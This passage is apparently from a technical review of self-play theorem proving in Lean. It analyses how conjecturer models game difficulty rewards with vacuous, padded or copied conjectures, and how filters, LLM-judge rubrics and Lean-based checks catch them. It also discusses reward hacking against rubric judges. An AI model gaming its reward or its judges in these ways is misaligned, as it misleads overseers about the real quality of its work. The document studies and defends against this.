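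Selecting conjectures by difficulty can therefore produce a strong prover, but these scores do not measure how many of the conjectures were empty. Bailey and colleagues later ran STP on their own 3,323 targets, and their system overtook STP after about a million generated proofs. That comparison does not isolate the effect of STP's filters, because the systems also train their provers differently and start from different seeds.

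### Testing the filters on each kind of degenerate conjecture

The table applies STP's first four rules to the four kinds of degenerate conjecture. The entries follow from the rules' definitions, not from inspecting STP's output.

| Rule | Vacuous | Trivial instance | Restatement | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate above 0, at most 1/4 | Removes obvious contradictions | Removes those the prover recognises | Misses copies of hard seeds | Removes light padding |
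| Proof uses the seed lemma | Misses contradictions that involve the lemma | Misses instances of the lemma | Misses copies of the seed | Misses padding around the lemma |
| Lowest 20% by proof length ÷ statement length | Removes some long statements with short proofs | Misses many short statements | Misses faithful copies | Removes some |
| Exact-match de-duplication | Removes repeats only | Removes repeats only | Misses renamed copies | Removes repeats only |

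The pass-rate rule removes whatever the prover proves easily, which includes most openly trivial statements, but it does little against well-disguised ones. With the random-choice prover described above, a conclusion with eight alternatives has a 97% chance of receiving between one and eight proofs in 32 attempts. More attempts make the measurement more accurate, but they also make the padded statement more likely to be proved at least once. Its chance of going unproved falls from about a third with eight attempts to 1.4% with 32.

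Copies of hard seeds also earn reward. A statement needs only one accepted proof to be a seed, so the prover may succeed on as few as 1 in 32 attempts, and a renamed copy should be about as hard. The copy becomes easier as the prover trains on the seed's proof, which limits how long copying can earn reward. When *CompassPlay* rewarded similarity to the seed's proof, copying became widespread.

The seed-lemma rule tests relevance by keeping a conjecture close to its seed, but it can be counterproductive against empty statements. A direct instance of the lemma passes, since its proof is just the lemma applied to some values. If the lemma is that squares are never negative, the conclusion "x² ≥ 0 or xy = 17" also passes, as does a vacuous statement that assumes x² = −1 and uses the lemma to derive a contradiction. If the lemma is the proposition True, requiring a proof to use it does not restrict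 the conjecture at all.

The elegancy filter is the only one of the four that targets padding. The `padded` theorem shown earlier has about 90 characters before its proof and 20 in the proof, so it scores 0.22. A long statement with a short proof is often a simple fact surrounded by clutter. But the trivial instance "6 divides 7⁵⁰ − 1" scores 0.39, because its statement is short too. The filter can also penalise good theorems, such as one with several necessary hypotheses and a short proof from the library.

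The cut-off is relative, so the filter always removes a fifth of the remaining conjectures. If 60% were padded and the scores ranked every padded statement below every clean one, the filter would remove a third of the padded statements, and half of the survivors would still be padded. If none were padded, it would still discard a fifth of them. The scores can also be noisy. A conjecture with one accepted proof is scored from that proof alone, so a rambling proof can make a padded statement look acceptable.

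De-duplication is the weakest check, because renaming one variable avoids an exact match. In the Isabelle version of STP, Dong and Ma also reject a conjecture if the `solve_direct` tactic shows that it is equivalent to its seed. They describe this check only for Isabelle.

The reweighting step favors conjectures close in topic to the unproved targets, but it could also favor one kind of vacuous conjecture. If a conjecture copies an unproved target and adds a hypothesis that contradicts the others, it is provable and may be hard enough to satisfy the pass-rate rule. Because it shares nearly all its text with the target, its embedding is probably close and its weight high. Dong and Ma do not report this possible weakness.

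All these filters choose training data only for the conjecturer. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a study of self-play on programs, separates the proposer's reward for difficulty from a "data gate" that decides which tasks enter the training pool. STP's gate for the prover is much looser than its selection for the conjecturer. The prover trains on accepted proofs of any conjecture with a pass rate below 1/2, including conjectures that fail the lemma rule or the elegancy filter. Rejecting a padded statement discourages the conjecturer from writing similar ones, but the prover still learns from its proof.

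### A weakened theorem that may still teach something

Dong and Ma's example about remainders shows how hard it can be to call a conjecture empty. With shorter names, the seed and the conjecture are:

```
theorem seed       (n k : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) : n - 1 ∣ n ^ k - 1
theorem conjecture (x n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) : (x ^ n - 1) % (x - 1) ≤ 1
```

The sign % gives the remainder after division. A natural number that is at most 1 is either 0 or 1, so the conclusion amounts to an "or" statement whose second alternative never occurs. The hypothesis is also unnecessary. In the seed, it applied to the base of the power, where it prevents division by zero in ordinary mathematics, but in the conjecture it applies to the exponent and has no effect. By the definitions used here, the conjecture is a padded statement built on a known theorem.

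Dong and Ma doubt that any dataset would include such a statement, but to write it the model had to use the fact that if a divides b, then b leaves remainder 0 when divided by a. A prover can use that step in other proofs. In another of their examples, the model proves that 24 divides p² − q² for certain primes by working with remainders throughout. A prover may also learn something from the loose bound, since the natural way to prove "at most 1" is to prove the stronger claim "equal to 0" first.

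However, the prover could learn the same link between divisibility and remainders from a conjecture that the remainder equals 0, which would also be a cleaner result to reuse. STP's overall results cannot show whether the looser version helps or wastes effort, because the benchmark gain from including conjectures in the final training stage is an average over good conjectures, odd ones like this and any worthless ones.

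### Specification gaming or an incomplete objective?

A statement with a hidden contradiction meets the definition of specification gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, because it can earn a reward of 7/8 and nobody wanted it. The term usually brings to mind a wrong answer that fools a grader, but here the proofs are right and the checker has made no mistake. The argument for using the term concerns the conjecturer, whose output is the statement.

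Dong and Ma say they want diverse, relevant, approachable and challenging conjectures that give the prover enough to learn from. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues prompted the conjecturer to produce a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but based its reward only on the pass rate. They describe conjecturers as learning to "hack" such rewards.

The opposing view is that this is ordinary optimisation of an incomplete objective. The designers asked for provable statements of a certain difficulty and got them, and the conjecturer exploited no bug and broke no rule of Lean. On this view, "gaming" and "hacking" imply a cunning that the training process need not involve. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They write that an unexpected route to high reward is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can achieve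 the objective it was given, but that it is a problem for someone who wanted the intended outcome.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with a 2022 mathematical account of when a reward can be hacked relative to an intended objective, as distinct from being misspecified more broadly. Such an account might settle the matter, but applying it requires stating the intended objective precisely, and mathematical content is hard to define.

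*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* treats STP's need for an elegancy filter and Minimo's long conjectures as signs of the same problem, a tendency towards artificially complex theorems. Under the paper's assumptions, even a conjecturer that moves at random between related theorems lets the number of provable theorems grow exponentially, but those theorems could all be increasingly complex arithmetic problems. The paper therefore proposes a second objective, which also counts the theorems within a fixed number of steps of something the prover can already prove. For the same number of provable theorems, this count can be much larger if they are spread out than if they are clustered. The objective captures variety, which is only part of what makes a theorem worth stating.

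Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the robot arm that flipped the block to a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds. The hidden contradiction belongs near the flipped block, and the remainder conjecture is somewhere in between. "Specification gaming" describes the hidden contradiction well, provided the term implies no intent, but it doesn't describe the remainder conjecture well.

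Both views call for a better reward, but they differ on how long a fix is likely to last. Adding a reasonable term for content should be enough if that is all the objective lacks, but if optimisation tends to find whatever the reward leaves out, each fix may move the problem elsewhere. STP's filters give some reason to expect the second outcome. A rule against long statements with short proofs discourages simple padding, but a statement with contradictory hypotheses would still pass if the contradiction took many lines to derive.

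## What did long training runs produce when difficulty was rewarded?

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for about 200 rounds, then repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. Without the quality score, most conjectures came to have "or" in their conclusions. The prover had more conjectures to train on than in the full system but solved fewer of the target theorems.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

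Bailey and colleagues call their system Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). It starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained extensively to write Lean proofs. One copy serves as the prover and another as the conjecturer. A third, the Guide, receives each conjecture with its target theorem and scores the conjecture's quality. Training updates the prover and the conjecturer but not the Guide.

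The targets come from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of grade school to undergraduate problems translated automatically into Lean. Bailey and colleagues first removed problems that existing provers found easy. They also had one prover attempt the negation of every problem and dropped those it proved false. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random and removed those a language model judged unprovable, which left 3,323.

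In each round, the conjecturer writes one statement for every target still unsolved, and the prover makes eight attempts at each target and each conjecture. The prover then trains on its correct proofs of any target or conjecture with a pass rate of at most one half. The conjecturer's reward is the difficulty reward, 1 − s with its cut-offs, multiplied by the Guide's score. The targets alone account for 26,584 attempts per round, and the main run produced over 6 billion tokens.

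As a baseline, Bailey and colleagues trained the prover on the targets without any conjectures. After 4 million generations (a generation is one output sampled from a model), the baseline had solved about 59% of the targets, leaving 1,346 unsolved. SGS passed the baseline's estimated long-run limit in fewer than 80 rounds. After 8 million generations, it had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline had not.

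After 6.3 million generations, SGS had also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solves with four attempts at each target. By then, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is the better prover in general. But it shows that the loop kept producing useful training material for a long time.

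### Conclusions full of "or"

The run without the Guide was otherwise identical to the main run. The conjecturer still received an unsolved target and instructions to propose a simpler, useful lemma, but its reward depended only on difficulty.

At about 4 million generations, this conjecturer began to produce many more statements of suitable difficulty than the full system did. The share of its conclusions containing "or" rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels throughout.

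An "or" in a conclusion is not always padding. The theorem that x² − 5x + 6 = 0 implies "x = 2 or x = 3" needs both alternatives, and many of the "or" conclusions among the targets may be of this kind. Bailey and colleagues do not report how many alternatives the proofs used. Still, there is good evidence that the conjecturer had found padding to be an easy way to make statements difficult: the conclusions were long, a printed example was convoluted, and the extra training material did not help with the targets.

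The change also came late, at around 4 million generations. The main run used 6.3 million generations in about 200 rounds, so at a similar rate the change would fall at roughly round 127. A run of 100 rounds would probably not have shown it. Bailey and colleagues give the length of their runs as one reason they saw a problem that earlier researchers had not. STP's run in Lean produced more proofs, but it lasted only 48 rounds and filtered its conjectures.

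*CompassPlay* trained the same base model on the same 3,323 targets for 150 rounds. One of its runs also used the difficulty reward alone, although its conjecturer started from solved targets. An audit of that run at round 39 found that only 0.27% of the eligible conjectures were pure renamings of their seeds. However, the audit measured how closely conjectures resembled their seeds, not how they were padded, and it was done well before the stage when Bailey and colleagues saw conclusions lengthen. The finding about "or" therefore still depends on a single run.

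### How much the padding cost

To estimate where each run would end up with unlimited compute, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

share solved after C generations = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the limit the curve approaches, M is the number of generations at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how fast it rises. The fitted limit A was 67.1% for the full system and 65.5% without the Guide, a gap of 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems.

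The gap is no larger than the uncertainty in the fits. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times on random halves of its data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both limits had independent errors of that size, the error in their difference would be about 1.1 × √2, or 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap. Dropping the last 30% of the main run's data also lowered its fitted limit by 1.6%. These tests only measure how much the fit depends on the data points from one run, so they don't show how much a second run with a different random seed would differ.

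At every point in training, the system with the Guide had solved more targets than the system without it. It was already ahead during the long period before conclusions filled up with "or", so padding cannot explain the whole difference. The Guide probably also helped early on by favouring conjectures that were relevant to their targets.

Both versions did much better than the baseline without conjectures, so a conjecturer trained only on difficulty was still useful, even though most of its later output was convoluted. The run without the Guide also shows that the usual signs of healthy training can mislead. Judged only by the number of conjectures of suitable difficulty, it looked better than the full system.

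### Hiding the target and freezing the conjecturer

Bailey and colleagues ran two further variants, neither of which used the Guide. In one, the conjecturer saw no targets and received only a general request for a meaningful theorem. Its reward depended only on difficulty. In the other, the conjecturer saw the targets but received no training.

| Run | Conjecturer sees a target | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Targets solved |
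|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most (fitted limit 67.1%) |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly fewer (fitted limit 65.5%) |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer again, but more than the baseline |
| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No more than the baseline |
| Baseline | No conjectures | No conjectures | No | About 59% after 4 million generations |

Hiding the target did far more damage than removing the Guide. The conjecturer still produced many statements that were hard for the prover, but Bailey and colleagues describe them as completely useless for solving more targets. This happened even though the prompt asked for meaningful theorems. A prompt affects what a model writes at the start, but training reinforces whatever earns reward, and this reward did not depend on meaning or relevance.

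Freezing the conjecturer is the simplest way to prevent it from learning to exploit its reward. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, similarly used a fixed model to write variations of a problem. In SGS, the prover soon mastered the kinds of statements that the fixed conjecturer tended to write, so the number of conjectures worth training on fell over time. As that number falls, the method becomes equivalent to the baseline.

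This decline also suggests why padding appeared when it did. As the prover improves, simple lemmas related to the targets stop being difficult, and padding is an easy way to replace the lost difficulty. A ban on Lean's `try` tactic may also have helped keep "or" statements difficult. Bailey and colleagues gave no reward for proofs that used `try`, because the prover often got stuck in infinite loops with it. The tactic runs another tactic and carries on if that fails, so the ban removed one natural way to test alternatives in turn. Lean has other ways to do this, and nobody has tested whether the ban made a difference.

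In another experiment, the difficulty reward produced almost no signal. Bailey and colleagues replaced the prover's training method with CISPO, which compares the attempts at each problem with one another. The prover was soon writing nearly the same proof on every attempt, so most statements had a pass rate of 0 or 1. Neither rate is rewarded, so the conjecturer learned nothing, even with the Guide in place. The prover solved essentially the same targets as it did with CISPO and no conjectures. A reward based on pass rates therefore needs a prover that keeps trying different proofs.

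### Longer conjectures in Minimo

Two years earlier, Poesia and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same tendency in Minimo, the system that starts from axioms alone. They ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each and measured how long the proofs became:

| Domain | Average proof, early round | Average proof, late round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
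| Group theory | 2.67 steps | 5 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 steps | 4.21 steps | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 steps | 3.35 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |

Minimo's conjectures became steadily harder by these figures, but the group theory conjecture with the nine-step proof was only e = e, one of the early conjectures, padded with multiplications by e. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* describes such conjectures as longer "rather than deeper". That is a fair reading of the example, although Poesia and colleagues do not put it that way or report how long the statements were.

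They attributed this to Minimo's fixed library, since proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. That explanation does not apply to SGS, where both the conjecturer and the prover could use all of Mathlib. Both systems rewarded difficulty without penalizing length, though Minimo discarded any conjecture that was unfinished after 150 tokens, which may have kept the effect small.

### How the Guide scores a conjecture

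The Guide gives each conjecture three ratings:

- Relevance, from 0 to 5. A 5 means that proving the conjecture would make the target dramatically easier. A 2 means that it only belongs to a similar area of mathematics. A 0 is for conjectures that are both unrelated and trivial, and for copies of the target, including copies with renamed variables.
- Complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4. A single clear claim gets 0, a few closely related alternatives get 2, and several unrelated alternatives get 3 or 4.
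- Redundancy, which is 1 if any premise is unnecessary and 0 otherwise.

If complexity is 3 or 4, the total score is 0. Otherwise,

score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

The highest possible score is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The "max" never has an effect, because none of the three terms can be negative when complexity is at most 2. The score multiplies the difficulty reward, so a conjecture that gets a zero from the Guide earns no reward, however difficult it is.

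In this example of how the rubric works, the target theorem is that if a, b and c are positive and a + b + c = 1, then 1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 9. The scores below come from applying the rubric by hand, and another reader might change the relevance ratings by about a point.

| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a and b are positive, then a/b + b/a ≥ 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
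| The same, with the unused hypothesis a³ + b ≤ 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| If a and b are positive, then a/b ≥ 1 or b/a ≥ 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A copy of the target with new variable names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| If a and b are positive, then a/b + b/a ≥ 2 or a = 17 or b < a − 5 | Any | 3 or 4 | Any | 0 |
| If a + b = 1 and ab = 1 for real a and b, then a/b + b/a ≥ 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 to 7 |

The first conjecture nearly solves the target. Multiplying 1/a + 1/b + 1/c by a + b + c, which equals 1, gives 3 plus three sums of the form a/b + b/a, each of which is at least 2. Adding two irrelevant alternatives to the conjecture's conclusion reduces its score from 8 to 0, so the exploit that appeared without the Guide gets no reward with it. Adding two related alternatives reduces the score by only two points.

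The copy's score is more surprising, because it gets the lowest relevance rating but keeps the two points for a simple conclusion and the one for having no redundant premises. In practice a copy would rarely receive a reward in SGS, because the conjecturer only works from targets the prover has never solved, and a copy is just as hard. If one of the eight attempts succeeded, the copy's reward before normalisation would be 3 × 7/8, or about 2.6 out of a possible 7. Copies are a greater risk when seeds are theorems the prover can already prove, as in STP and *CompassPlay*.

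The last conjecture is vacuous because no two real numbers have both sum 1 and product 1. The square of their difference would be 1 − 4 = −3, which is impossible. The rubric has no item for contradictory premises. The statement also passes the redundancy test, because the conclusion cannot be proved if either premise is removed. A careful judge might notice that the conjecture doesn't help with the target and rate its relevance at 2, but the total would still be 5. A judge that mistook it for a stronger version of the first lemma would give it 6 or 7.

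### A small penalty for padded hypotheses

The rubric gives a score of zero if the conclusion contains unrelated alternatives, but deducts only one point for unnecessary hypotheses, however many there are. A conjecturer could therefore move its padding from the conclusion to the hypotheses and lose only one point.

Suppose the prover has a 60% chance per attempt of proving a clean lemma with a Guide score of 8. By the formula for eight attempts, its expected difficulty reward is about 0.40, so the product is 3.2. Now suppose that adding several distracting hypotheses lowers the prover's chance to 26% and the Guide's score to 7. The difficulty reward rises to 0.65 and the product to about 4.6. Padding the lemma would raise its reward by more than 40%, ignoring the rule that gives nothing to the easiest conjectures. The success rates are invented, and a good prover may quickly learn to ignore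 irrelevant hypotheses. No published result shows that this happened in SGS.

Bailey and colleagues report that the average Guide score started high and stayed high while the difficulty reward rose. If the Guide's ratings were accurate, this rules out a collapse of the kind the rubric penalises heavily. There could still have been a drift that lowered the score by one point, or one that the ratings missed. Similarly, the measurements of "or" and of conclusion length show that the Guide prevented the flaws named in its rubric, but they could not reveal other kinds of flaw.

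Before training the conjecturer, SGS rescales each batch of rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the quality of a whole batch fell, its best conjecture would still receive the full reward. The Guide therefore compares conjectures with one another, not with a fixed standard.

### Writing a rubric from observed flaws

Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric by trial and error. They did a long test run, read the conjectures, identified flaws and changed the prompt so that the Guide would give conjectures with those flaws lower scores. They note that the details of the prompt greatly affect what the conjecturer produces.

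This is a sensible way to repair a reward, but it covers only flaws that appeared during the test run and that a reader noticed. A conclusion with twelve alternatives looks wrong at a glance, but a contradiction between two hypotheses may take a calculation to find, and the statement can otherwise look like a normal lemma. Although the prompt for selecting targets mentions contradictory premises, the Guide's rubric does not. Bailey and colleagues do not report how many of SGS's conjectures were vacuous, so the rubric may omit contradictory premises because they were rare or because nobody detected them.

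Bailey and colleagues have released their code with a separate script for each variant, including the one without the Guide. The scripts save proof data during training, so anyone who repeated the runs could check the proved conjectures for contradictions.

Research on other subjects suggests that unlisted flaws matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model awarding points from a list of criteria. They wanted to distinguish mistakes in applying the criteria from gaps in the criteria themselves. In a medical run with a strong judge, three leading models that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. When the same class of judges compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's for 78.4%.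 The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid. The Guide's rubric is better balanced, since two of its three ratings penalise faults and one of them can cancel the whole reward. But it has the same underlying difficulty, because listing the features of a good lemma is easier than listing every way a lemma can be empty.

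### Language-model judges as filters

Even with a complete rubric, the ratings would depend on the model applying it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B follows instructions poorly because its training focused on Lean. It gave ratings in the right format only 54.7% of the time until Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 sample ratings from GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, which raised the figure to over 99%. The fine-tuning was meant to fix the format, but it may also have taught the Guide something about how to rate. The success of SGS is therefore not clean evidence that a prover can judge its own conjectures unaided.

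The Guide also does not run Lean. It decides whether a premise is necessary by reading the statement, without seeing a proof. *ProofPatch* (2026) gives some idea of how reliable such reading is. A language model judged whether Lean statements matched their informal originals, and was right about 84.5% of the time. It flagged 40 of the 47 statements that formal checks had shown to be false or contradictory. For five of the seven it missed, the reference label agreed with the formal check. The total of 47 does not separate false statements from contradictory ones. The judge also had an informal original to compare with, which a self-play conjecture lacks.

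Judging mathematical quality is harder than spotting a mistranslation. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) used 218 declarations from proposed additions to Mathlib, each with a first version that reviewers had sent back and a later one that Mathlib accepted. Six language models, which could search the library as it stood at the time, scored both versions on five qualities, including the quality of the statement. The best model scored the accepted version higher in 80.8% of cases and the weakest in 63.5%. Two versions of the same contribution may differ only slightly, so a judge would probably do better at separating a clean lemma from a badly padded one. However, the Guide has to work without the library search.

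Judges like these can improve a dataset even if they make many mistakes. Mistakes do more harm in training, because the conjecturer can learn to produce statements that the judge overrates. SGS generates over a thousand conjectures per round, and training makes the conjecturer more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including statements that the Guide overrated.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this process. They trained models on fixed medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, and had a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 steps. In one medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. The training judge's score alone would have looked like steady progress,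 so the steady Guide score in SGS is weak evidence that quality held up. The number of targets solved is better evidence, because Lean checks the proofs.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. In the science runs, this raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points. The method always keeps at least three criteria, and the Guide has only three, so using it in SGS would require a longer rubric.

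In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the judge also decided whether answers were correct. A model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and trained on its own verdicts about those answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When models from two other families also had to agree, the three judges together still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

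SGS avoids this failure because Lean checks every proof, so the Guide cannot make a false statement count as proved. But Lean does not check relevance or redundancy. Zhou found that requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. That remedy is hard to apply to relevance, because a target can have many useful lemmas, and one that differs from the judge's own choice may still be useful.

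### A Guide that learns

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems. They are concerned less about exploitation than about usefulness, because the kind of conjecture that helps the prover will change as the prover improves, and a fixed model with a fixed rubric cannot adapt. They suggest training the Guide on the prover's later results, for example by giving a high rating to conjectures whose target the prover solves soon afterwards.

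Such a Guide could learn to reject empty statements that no one had thought to list, provided those statements do not help. The rating would also depend on Lean's check of the target, which a conjecturer cannot influence by writing a statement that only looks good.

It is hard to tell which conjectures helped the prover solve a target. Bailey and colleagues examined the last 300 targets that SGS solved and found that the prover trained on a target's conjectures more often as it got closer to solving that target. This would happen if the conjectures helped, but also if the prover were simply getting better at the topic, which would make both the conjectures and the target easier. A Guide trained on timing alone could therefore rate padded or vacuous conjectures highly because they happened to accompany targets that the prover was about to solve anyway.

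## How can contradictory or unneeded hypotheses be detected?

The Guide in SGS judges a conjecture by reading it, so it can easily miss a contradiction that takes a calculation to find. Lean can provide firmer evidence. If Lean accepts a proof of a suitably altered statement, that proof shows that the original's hypotheses are contradictory or that one of them is unneeded, depending on the alteration.

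The vacuous theorem from earlier is a convenient test case. Its hypotheses are that a, b and c are positive real numbers with a + b + c = 1 and abc = 1, and its conclusion is that a⁵ + b = 2026c.

### Replacing the conclusion with False

The most direct check keeps the hypotheses, puts False in place of the conclusion and searches for a proof:

```
theorem false_check (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
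    (hsum : a + b + c = 1) (hprod : a * b * c = 1) : False
```

The prover now has only the hypotheses to work with, so it can't spend time on a⁵ + b. Three positive numbers with sum 1 are each below 1, so their product is also below 1, which contradicts `hprod`. If Lean accepts a proof like this, the hypotheses are certainly contradictory.

Xin and colleagues used this check, which they called hypothesis rejection, to clean the training data for DeepSeek-Prover. They started from 869,659 mathematics problems in ordinary language and had a model translate them into Lean. The model graded each translation, and they dropped those it rated "fair" or "poor". The model then tried to prove False from each statement's hypotheses, and they dropped every statement where it succeeded. The two filters left 712,073 statements, so they removed about 18% if each problem produced one translation. Xin and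 colleagues don't report how many statements the contradiction check removed.

For each remaining statement, they searched for a proof of the conclusion and a proof of its negation at the same time, from the same hypotheses, and stopped at the first success. They reason that a proof of one shows that the other cannot be proved, but this holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. In the example, a⁵ + b = 2026c and a⁵ + b ≠ 2026c both have proofs, so letting both searches finish would be another way to expose a contradiction.

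Failing to prove False from a conjecture's hypotheses does not show that they are consistent, because the prover may have missed the contradiction. A failed search is stronger evidence in self-play, where a vacuous conjecture earns reward only if the prover has already proved it. If the conclusion is unrelated to the hypotheses, every proof must use the contradiction, so the version ending in False should be at least as easy to prove. At the 26% success rate that maximises the difficulty reward, eight attempts would all fail only about 9% of the time, compared with 66% at a 5% success rate. The check adds eight attempts per conjecture, as many as SGS already makes.

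The check raises a false alarm on nonexistence theorems written like `fermat`, which already end in False. Exempting these statements fixes the problem without letting arbitrary conclusions through. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that ends in aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ needs no exemption, because its remaining hypotheses, such as a > 0 and n ≥ 3, are easy to satisfy. Wieferich's theorem would still cause a false alarm if the prover were strong enough to find the contradiction in the theorem's hypotheses.

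Assumed results can also contradict one another even when no single statement looks suspicious. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* describes an audit for such contradictions. An AI agent spent several hours trying to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15 and looking for counterexamples to the theorems taken from the literature. The dimension 15 result seemed out of reach, but contradictory assumptions would have made it provable. The project also proved some of the assumed theorems in Lean, which removed them from the hypotheses.

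### Recompiling the proof with an opaque conclusion

*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a check that needs no search but does need a finished proof. It replaces the conclusion with a placeholder, VacQ, about which Lean knows nothing, and recompiles the existing proof. For the example, this amounts to:

```
theorem opaque_check (VacQ : Prop) (a b c : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hsum : a + b + c = 1) (hprod : a * b * c = 1) : VacQ := by
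  have h : a * b * c ≤ 1 / 27 := ...
  exfalso
  linarith
```

The original proof compiles unchanged because `exfalso` discards the goal. VacQ can be any proposition, including False, so a proof that compiles here also proves that the hypotheses are contradictory.

This takes only one compilation per proof. A numerical check in the same project, which compares both sides of a formula at sample points, took about 77 seconds and cost about 20 cents per statement.

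However, the result depends on how the proof is written. One common way to prove that two numbers are equal is to show that each is at most the other:

```
  apply le_antisymm
  · nlinarith [...]
  · nlinarith [...]
```

Both halves of the proof may depend on the contradiction. But `le_antisymm` applies only to an equation, so the first line fails on VacQ and the check doesn't detect the contradiction.

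The check also misses any contradiction that the proof doesn't use. If the conclusion were a² ≥ 0, the lemma `sq_nonneg a` would prove it without any hypotheses but would not prove VacQ. This may be why the vacuity check in *Beyond LLM Judge* flagged none of the 20 statements in which the project had planted impossible hypotheses. A proof of the original theorem would normally still work with an extra hypothesis, but it would not prove VacQ. GPT-5.5, which compared each statement with its source, flagged all 20, but a self-play conjecture has no source to compare with.

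When the recompiled proof succeeds, the only false alarms are the nonexistence theorems and Wieferich-like cases that the False check also flags. The project's full vacuity check gives more false alarms because it also flags statements that simple tactics such as `rfl` and `simp` can prove. On three outside datasets, 21 of its 39 flags were false alarms. Two of those datasets contain no proofs, so the opaque-conclusion test could not run on them.

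### Finding values that satisfy the hypotheses

Values that satisfy every hypothesis, called a witness, prove that the hypotheses are consistent. No witness exists for the example, but if the sum were 3 instead of 1, a = b = c = 1 would work:

```
example : ∃ a b c : ℝ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
    a + b + c = 3 ∧ a * b * c = 1 := ⟨1, 1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

Checking a witness usually takes little computation, but finding one can be hard. Three random real numbers will almost never sum to exactly 3, whereas trying small whole numbers quickly finds (1, 1, 1). Ammanamanchi and colleagues use this method in their search for counterexamples, with integers from −10 to 10.

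Again, failing to find a witness does not prove that the hypotheses are contradictory. Without the positivity conditions, the example has real solutions, such as roughly −0.657, −0.657 and 2.315. But in 1960 J. W. S. Cassels proved that no three rational numbers have a sum and a product both equal to 1. A program that tried only fractions and finite decimals would therefore never find a witness, even though the hypotheses are consistent.

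More systematic tools exist for Isabelle. *Generative Logic* (2025) explains that Quickcheck evaluates a conjecture on concrete values, while Nitpick searches for a finite counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. Both can test whether hypotheses are consistent when given the conjecture "these hypotheses imply False", because any counterexample satisfies all the hypotheses and so shows they are consistent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such methods are hard to adapt to Lean's richer type system, though the tool Chako connects Lean to a model finder.

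Quickcheck and Nitpick, as usually run, do not detect vacuous conjectures, because these are true and have no counterexample. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a system that generates many conjectures, discards those that either tool can refute, and temporarily adopts others as axioms to see whether they help prove a goal. Discarding false conjectures is essential because a false axiom could be used to prove anything, but this filter leaves vacuous conjectures among the candidates.

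A witness can also give false reassurance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an inequality whose Lean version assumes both a₀ < a₁ < … < aₙ and aₙ = a₀. They class these premises as contradictory, which is right for n ≥ 1. But the statement as they print it also allows n = 0, where the sequence has a single term and both premises hold. The hypotheses are therefore consistent, and no proof of False from them exists, although the theorem is vacuous in every case of interest.

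### Dropping one hypothesis at a time

To find unneeded hypotheses, one can remove each in turn and look for either a proof or a counterexample. In the example:

- Without a + b + c = 1, the values a = b = c = 1 satisfy the other hypotheses but make the conclusion 2 = 2026, so this hypothesis is needed.
- Without abc = 1, the values a = b = c = 1/3 are a counterexample, so this one is needed too.
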